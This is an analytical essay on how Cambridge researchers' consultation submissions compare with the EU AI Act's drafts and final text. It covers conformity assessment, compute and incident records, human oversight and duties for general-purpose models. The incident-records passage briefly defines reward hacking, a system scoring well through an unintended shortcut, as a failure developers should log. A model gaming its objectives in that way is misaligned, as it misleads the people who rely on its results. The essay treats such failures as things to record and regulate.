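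The memorandum's figure more likely comes from the position papers and written comments, where respondents could describe a model in their own words and business associations were well represented. Leaving out people who skipped the question can't explain the difference, because fewer questionnaire respondents supported self-assessment than external assessment. "Risk self-assessment" might also mean that a firm judges how risky its system is, rather than certifying that the system meets the law. The questionnaire is the better guide to respondents as a whole, and external assessment had a modest lead there. Businesses, however, preferred self-assessment to external assessment, though their first choice was the combination.

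The two organisations that disagreed about small firms also took different sides in the wider argument. The Centre for the Governance of AI held a view close to that of the Cambridge response, and called self-assessment neither sufficient nor fair given the potentially catastrophic risks in the high-risk class. In a footnote, it allowed that self-assessment might suit some tiers if the law had a finer scale of risk. The Cambridge response also called for more tiers, but didn't suggest self-assessment for any of them. That would have been a useful compromise, because it would have reserved scarce assessors for the most dangerous systems. The 2021 proposal did split the work between self-assessment and outside assessors, but largely according to whether a product law already required an outside assessor.

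DIGITALEUROPE wanted to rely mainly on companies' internal governance, supported by industry standards. It proposed a voluntary certificate for a company's development process, which would let the company release new versions without a fresh assessment each time. It wanted any new conformity assessment to be a self-assessment, limited to the gravest threats to health and safety. The Commission's choice of who should assess recruitment software was closer to DIGITALEUROPE's position than to the Cambridge one. But the Commission made the assessment compulsory and extended it to systems that mainly threaten fundamental rights, which DIGITALEUROPE had not wanted.

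### A CV-screening tool under each plan

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and has trained it on a client's past hiring decisions. The software has learned to mark down gaps in employment, which puts many mothers at a disadvantage. The company tests it by submitting identical CVs under men's and women's names, finds no difference in the rankings and concludes that the software is fair.

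All three plans treat the tool as high-risk, but they handle it differently:

| Stage | White Paper | Submission | 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Prior assessment, possibly by a notified body | Assessment by an independent testing centre | Internal control by the company |
| Trial with real applicants | No specific rule | Only in coordination with a testing centre | Optional sandbox |
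| Tool already in use | No specific rule | Must pass the assessment | Exempt until it changes significantly |
| Major update | Possible repeat assessment | Further checks after sale | New internal control |

Under the submission's plan, an experienced assessor would probably test for career gaps and could stop the sale. Under the 2021 proposal, the company could rely on its own test, declare that the tool complied, attach the CE mark (the EU's sign of conformity) and enter the tool in a public database. An authority might find the problem later by examining the training data, but it would first have to select this tool for examination. The difference matters most when a company, like this one, has checked in good faith and missed a problem.

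### Criticism and the adopted Act

Legal scholars soon criticised the reliance on internal control. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that providers of nearly all stand-alone systems would assess themselves, and that even the biometric exception would no longer apply once standards existed. They also doubted that standards bodies had the expertise to settle questions of fundamental rights. In a joint opinion the same year, the EU's data protection authorities asked for third-party assessment as the general rule for high-risk AI.

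In their feedback of August 2021, Clarke and colleagues did not join the objections to internal control, although five of them had made outside assessment their main request in the Cambridge response a year earlier. They called themselves "generally very supportive" of the proposal and recommended that providers assess a wider range of harms, taking for granted that providers would do the assessing. They didn't explain the change. They may have thought the question was settled, or preferred to focus on amendments that were more likely to succeed.

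The EU's 2024 Act kept internal control for the same seven headings of Annex III, and kept the choice for biometric systems that follow official standards. Two smaller changes brought it closer to the submission. Providers need an authority's approval to test Annex III systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, though 30 days without a reply from the authority can count as approval. The exemption for older systems remains, but providers and users of older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

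Under the 2024 text, the rules would apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both dates because the standards were late. The proposal was part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, and needed the agreement of the Parliament and the Council. The new dates would depend on when the standards were ready, but would be no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The Commission also proposed letting organisations apply once to become notified bodies under both the AI Act and a product law, which could ease the shortage of assessors. The proposal left internal control in place for recruitment tools.

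## Duties for high-risk systems and rules that keep up with AI

A conformity assessment is only as useful as the requirements that the assessor checks. The European Commission suggested some specific duties in the White Paper. Training data should cover dangerous situations and be representative enough to prevent unlawful discrimination. Developers should keep records of that data and of how they programmed, trained and tested the system. Buyers should be told the system's purpose, limits and accuracy. For robustness, results should be reproducible. The form of human oversight should suit the use.

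The larger requests by Belfield and colleagues would have added new duties, but some of their comments asked only for clearer terms. For example, they pointed out that many AI systems may not give exactly the same output twice, so "reproducible outcomes" needed a statistical definition. The 2021 proposal instead required systems to "perform consistently" and providers to test them against thresholds set in advance.

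### Records of compute, incidents and design

The submission proposed a legal duty for developers to record the compute (computational resources) used to build, test and validate each system. The idea came from *Toward Trustworthy AI*, a report that Miles Brundage and 58 co-authors, including Belfield and Ó hÉigeartaigh, had published two months earlier, in April 2020. The report covered ways for outsiders to check AI developers' claims about their systems. On compute, it recommended only that one or more laboratories measure a single project in detail and report whether others could do the same.

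The main argument was that compute records can reveal undeclared work. If a company rents 1,000 chips for 100 days and its records account for only a fifth of that computing time, an auditor can ask how the rest was used. The explanation may be innocent, for example that the chips stood idle or trained another product. To make this comparison, the auditor also needs to know the company's total compute, which a record for one system does not include. The submission did not ask for that total, so its proposal would have given auditors only one of the two figures they needed.

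Annex IV of the 2021 proposal, which lists the technical documents a provider must prepare, included "the computational resources used to develop, train, test and validate the AI system". This is close to the wording in the Cambridge response, and is one of the stronger signs that the response may have influenced the proposal. But the White Paper had already used the phrase "build, test and validate" about training methods, so both wordings may be adapted from it. The Commission also had a separate reason to ask about compute, because in the White Paper it wanted developers to consider AI's environmental impact, including "resource usage for the training of algorithms". The proposal included what the response had asked for, but the similar wording doesn't show that the response was the reason.

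The Cambridge response also called for developers to record incidents during development and use. Its examples included unexpected behaviour, overfitting (when a system learns its training examples too closely and fails on new ones) and reward hacking (when a system earns a high score through a shortcut its designers did not intend). Developers could then share these records anonymously in a database, so that firms could learn from each other's mistakes.

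Article 62 of the 2021 proposal was narrower. It required providers to report serious incidents, and malfunctions that broke laws protecting fundamental rights, within 15 days of learning of them. The European Commission defined serious incidents to include events that "might have led" to death or major damage, so some near misses counted. But the duty began only once a system was on the market, and the reports went to national authorities, with no arrangement for sharing the lessons with other developers. The adopted Act dropped near misses from the definition, which was a loss because they reveal faults before anyone is hurt.

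The third kind of record was an audit trail, a log of the steps taken from defining the problem to running the finished system. The Cambridge response compared it to an aircraft's flight recorder. The 2021 proposal covered most of this. Article 12 required systems to log events automatically while operating, and Annex IV required an account of the main design choices and signed, dated test reports. Providers had to keep the documentation for ten years. However, a provider could still write its account of the design after the work was done, whereas a trail recorded at each step is harder to revise later.

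### Shutdown, red-teaming and interacting systems

Belfield and colleagues argued that mistakes in high-risk uses are often hard to reverse, so finding and correcting them afterwards is not enough. They suggested that a system should stop operating if its inputs or outputs leave a predefined safe range. For instance, a program that calculates drug doses for adults would not calculate a dose for a child weighing 12 kilograms.

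This safeguard against obvious misuse is easy to add, but it has two limits. A patient of normal weight with a rare kidney disease would pass the check and might still get a dangerous dose. Stopping can also be dangerous, as when a self-driving car halts on a motorway, so some systems need a safe way to hand over control or slow down. The White Paper had already suggested a version of this idea in its discussion of human oversight, where a driverless car would stop operating when poor visibility made its sensors less reliable.

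To guard against attacks, the submission recommended red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who report bias or safety faults, and secure hardware, all methods from *Toward Trustworthy AI*. Article 15 of the 2021 proposal required resilience to errors and attacks, and named threats such as tampering with training data. It allowed providers to use backup or fail-safe plans, but mentioned neither a safe range nor red-teaming. In August 2021 Clarke and colleagues asked for both again and supplied wording for the article. Recital 75 of the adopted Act gives the example of a system that safely interrupts itself outside "predetermined boundaries". This is close to their request, although a recital only helps to interpret the law and imposes no duty.

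Belfield and colleagues opposed testing closely linked systems in isolation, because this can miss dangers that arise when the systems interact. Their example was the flash crash, in which trading algorithms that each seem safe react to one another and prices collapse. On 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, after a large automated sell order set off rapid trading.

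Article 15 partly followed this reasoning by requiring resilience to errors caused by interaction with people or other systems. But a company can't easily test its product against a competitor's secret algorithm. Someone with access to both would have to test them together or build a realistic simulation. An independent testing centre could do this more easily than a provider assessing itself, which is a further argument for outside assessment, though the Cambridge response did not make it.

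### Human oversight that works

A human reviewer may not catch a system's errors. People who use a system that is usually right tend to stop checking it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. The submission warned that the problem could get worse as systems improve, because operators would be less prepared for the rare failure. The operator could then become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for an accident they had little chance of preventing.

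Belfield and colleagues proposed, as one remedy, requiring people to check a random sample of outputs. They also suggested rules on how opaque a system may be, and limits on its speed or autonomy outside its intended setting. Random checks give an unbiased estimate of how often the system errs, which a review of complaints cannot do, but they may not keep reviewers alert. If a system makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions and a reviewer checks 100 a week, the reviewer will see an error about once every ten weeks. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting false images of weapons into baggage scans, and a firm could likewise plant known errors among the outputs.

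Article 14 of the 2021 proposal required that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, override its output and stop the system. *Automation Bias & the Proposal of the EU-Regulation on AI*, a legal analysis of the clause, describes an obligation to be aware of the bias. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, and the Commission did not adopt the random checks. It did require two people to confirm each match by a remote biometric identification system before anyone acted on it.

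The match on automation bias is weak evidence that the Cambridge response influenced the Commission. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission traced the requirements to its expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, which already included a question for developers about whether they had safeguards against overreliance on AI.

The submission also questioned whether more human involvement is always safer. In transport or energy, waiting for a person to approve each action could be dangerous. The submission recommended a reasonable time limit for human review of decisions already made, since a rejected job applicant gains little from a review that ends after someone else has taken the job. Article 14 did not set a time limit for these reviews.

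### Telling people about AI

The White Paper proposed that people should know when they are dealing with AI, except where this is immediately obvious. Belfield and colleagues warned that improvements in generated text, voices and video were making it less obvious. They wanted a clear notice every time, not a line in the terms and conditions. Article 52 of the 2021 proposal kept the exception for obvious cases in its rule for chatbots.

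The Cambridge response's more important request concerned decisions that a person delivers but AI has helped to make. An official might tell a claimant that she has lost her benefits after a program scored her as a likely fraudster. She can't challenge the score if she doesn't know about it. EU data protection law already required information about some fully automated decisions, but that rule could fail to cover this case because an official was involved.

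The submission would have required a notice whenever AI played a "substantive role", but it didn't define the term. A sensible reading would exclude a spelling checker and include a score that officials usually follow. Article 52 contained no such duty, but the adopted Act does. Organisations that use Annex III systems to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used. In most cases, a person seriously harmed by such a decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. The Act therefore meets the submission's request for listed high-risk uses, but not for other uses.

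### Reviewing and updating the rules

Even well-chosen duties can become outdated. The White Paper promised periodic reviews of the list of high-risk sectors, and the Cambridge response asked the Commission to carry out those reviews and evaluate the rules frequently.

Article 84 of the European Commission's 2021 proposal required the Commission to consider every year whether to change Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. The Commission also had to report on the whole law three years after the rules began to apply, and every four years after that. Under Article 7, it could add a use to Annex III without a new law, unless the Parliament or the Council objected within three months. But the use had to fall under one of the eight existing headings and be at least as risky as those already listed.

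The Commission could therefore have added a new kind of recruitment tool but not, for example, a personal assistant that gives financial advice. Such a limit has a constitutional basis, because the EU treaties let the Commission change only the non-essential parts of a law by this route, and a decision to regulate a whole new area of life arguably belongs to the Parliament and the Council. However, adding a new heading requires an ordinary amendment, which can take years.

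### Who answers for a general-purpose component

The submission also predicted that more firms would buy multi-purpose AI components from suppliers and build them into their own products. It recommended applying the requirements to the suppliers as well, because the component may be the part that most needs testing.

One company might adapt a general language model to summarise case law for judges, while another adapts the same model to suggest diagnoses to doctors. If the model sometimes cites sources that do not exist, the same flaw could produce a false court ruling in the first product and a false clinical trial in the second.

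There is a good case for making each of the two adapting companies solely responsible for its own product. Each knows who will use the product and for what, chooses the extra training and safeguards, and can decide not to sell it. The supplier can't test its model for every possible use. If one company is responsible, victims and regulators also know whom to pursue, and that company can demand information from the supplier by contract. Car makers, for instance, are responsible for the whole car even though they buy many of its parts.

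This works less well when the supplier is much larger than its customer. A small legal software firm may be unable to make a large AI company disclose its training data or test results. The firm can find some invented rulings by testing, but it can't correct their cause in the original model. And if 500 firms adapt that model, each must look for a fault that the supplier could have investigated once.

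The supplier should document and test what it controls, warn customers about known weaknesses and tell them about changes. The firm that adapts the system should be responsible for the particular use. The submission went too far in asking suppliers to follow "these requirements" without distinguishing between them, because a supplier can't, for example, design human oversight for a courtroom it knows nothing about.

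The 2021 proposal left nearly all the responsibility with the company that adapted a general model. The proposal's duties depended on a system's intended purpose, and a general model had no high-risk purpose until someone gave it one. Under Article 28, a company that changed the purpose of a high-risk system or substantially modified it became its provider in place of the original one. A recital contained a non-binding request that suppliers of pre-trained models cooperate "as appropriate".

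### The puppet problem

Some products sold as AI rely heavily on poorly paid people, a practice known as "fauxtomation". Belfield and colleagues feared that companies would use such workers as "puppets" to avoid AI rules. They wanted some of the requirements, including those on information and robustness, to apply to these products anyway.

The risk depends on whether software or people do the work. The 2021 proposal covered software that ranks job applicants even if an employee signs off on the result, because its definition of AI included software that makes recommendations. If people do all the ranking, there may be no AI system to regulate. Extending AI rules to them would be hard to justify, since an ordinary recruitment agency does the same work. Discrimination law covers both, and consumer law can deal with false claims that a product uses AI.

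Rules are harder to apply when AI does only part of the work. In 2021 Clarke and colleagues described a company that uses AI to find a pattern, destroys the model and has its staff apply the pattern by hand. They thought the same requirements should apply, but admitted that regulators would struggle to establish how much AI had contributed. This difficulty matters more under the adopted Act, because its exemption for listed systems depends partly on whether a system materially influences a decision. That gives a company a reason to describe its AI's role as marginal.

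### What was still missing in August 2021

Clarke and colleagues focused on new risks and returned to the 2020 submission's concern about harm to society. Their new example was digital assistants that distort markets and elections by steering people towards certain products or ideologies. They wanted providers to assess such harm and the Commission to consider it when classifying more uses as high-risk.

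They also noticed that the Commission could update several annexes but not Annex VIII, which listed the information that providers had to enter in the public database of stand-alone high-risk systems. They suggested that the database might one day need to include a model's size or the compute used to train it. The adopted Act met some of their requests:

| Request in August 2021 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|
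| Power to add high-risk uses outside the eight headings | No, but the Commission must consider the need for new headings by August 2028 and every four years after that |
| Attention to societal harm | Only for the most powerful general-purpose models |
| Rules for general-purpose systems | Yes, mainly through duties on those who supply the models |
| Power to update the contents of the public database | No |
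| Anonymous European database of incidents | No, although providers must report serious incidents |
| More ways to complain | Yes, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national authority |

The largest change concerned general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, their providers have had to prepare technical documentation, including the compute used for training, and tell companies that build on a model about its abilities and limits. They must also publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, and providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In the example of the legal and medical products, each company adapting the model would have a right to information that it previously had to negotiate for. The Act also requires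 suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and technical help they will provide, with an exception for some open-source tools. This division of duties is closer to what the submission recommended than the 2021 proposal was, and more workable than applying every requirement to every supplier.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. They must carry out adversarial testing (including red-teaming), reduce risks to society, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> basic calculations, a threshold the Commission can change. The submission had called for compute mainly as an aid to auditors, but under the Act the amount used in training helps determine which rules apply.

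A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories to the safety and security chapter commit to evaluating their most powerful models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control, and in many cases to bringing in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that they do.
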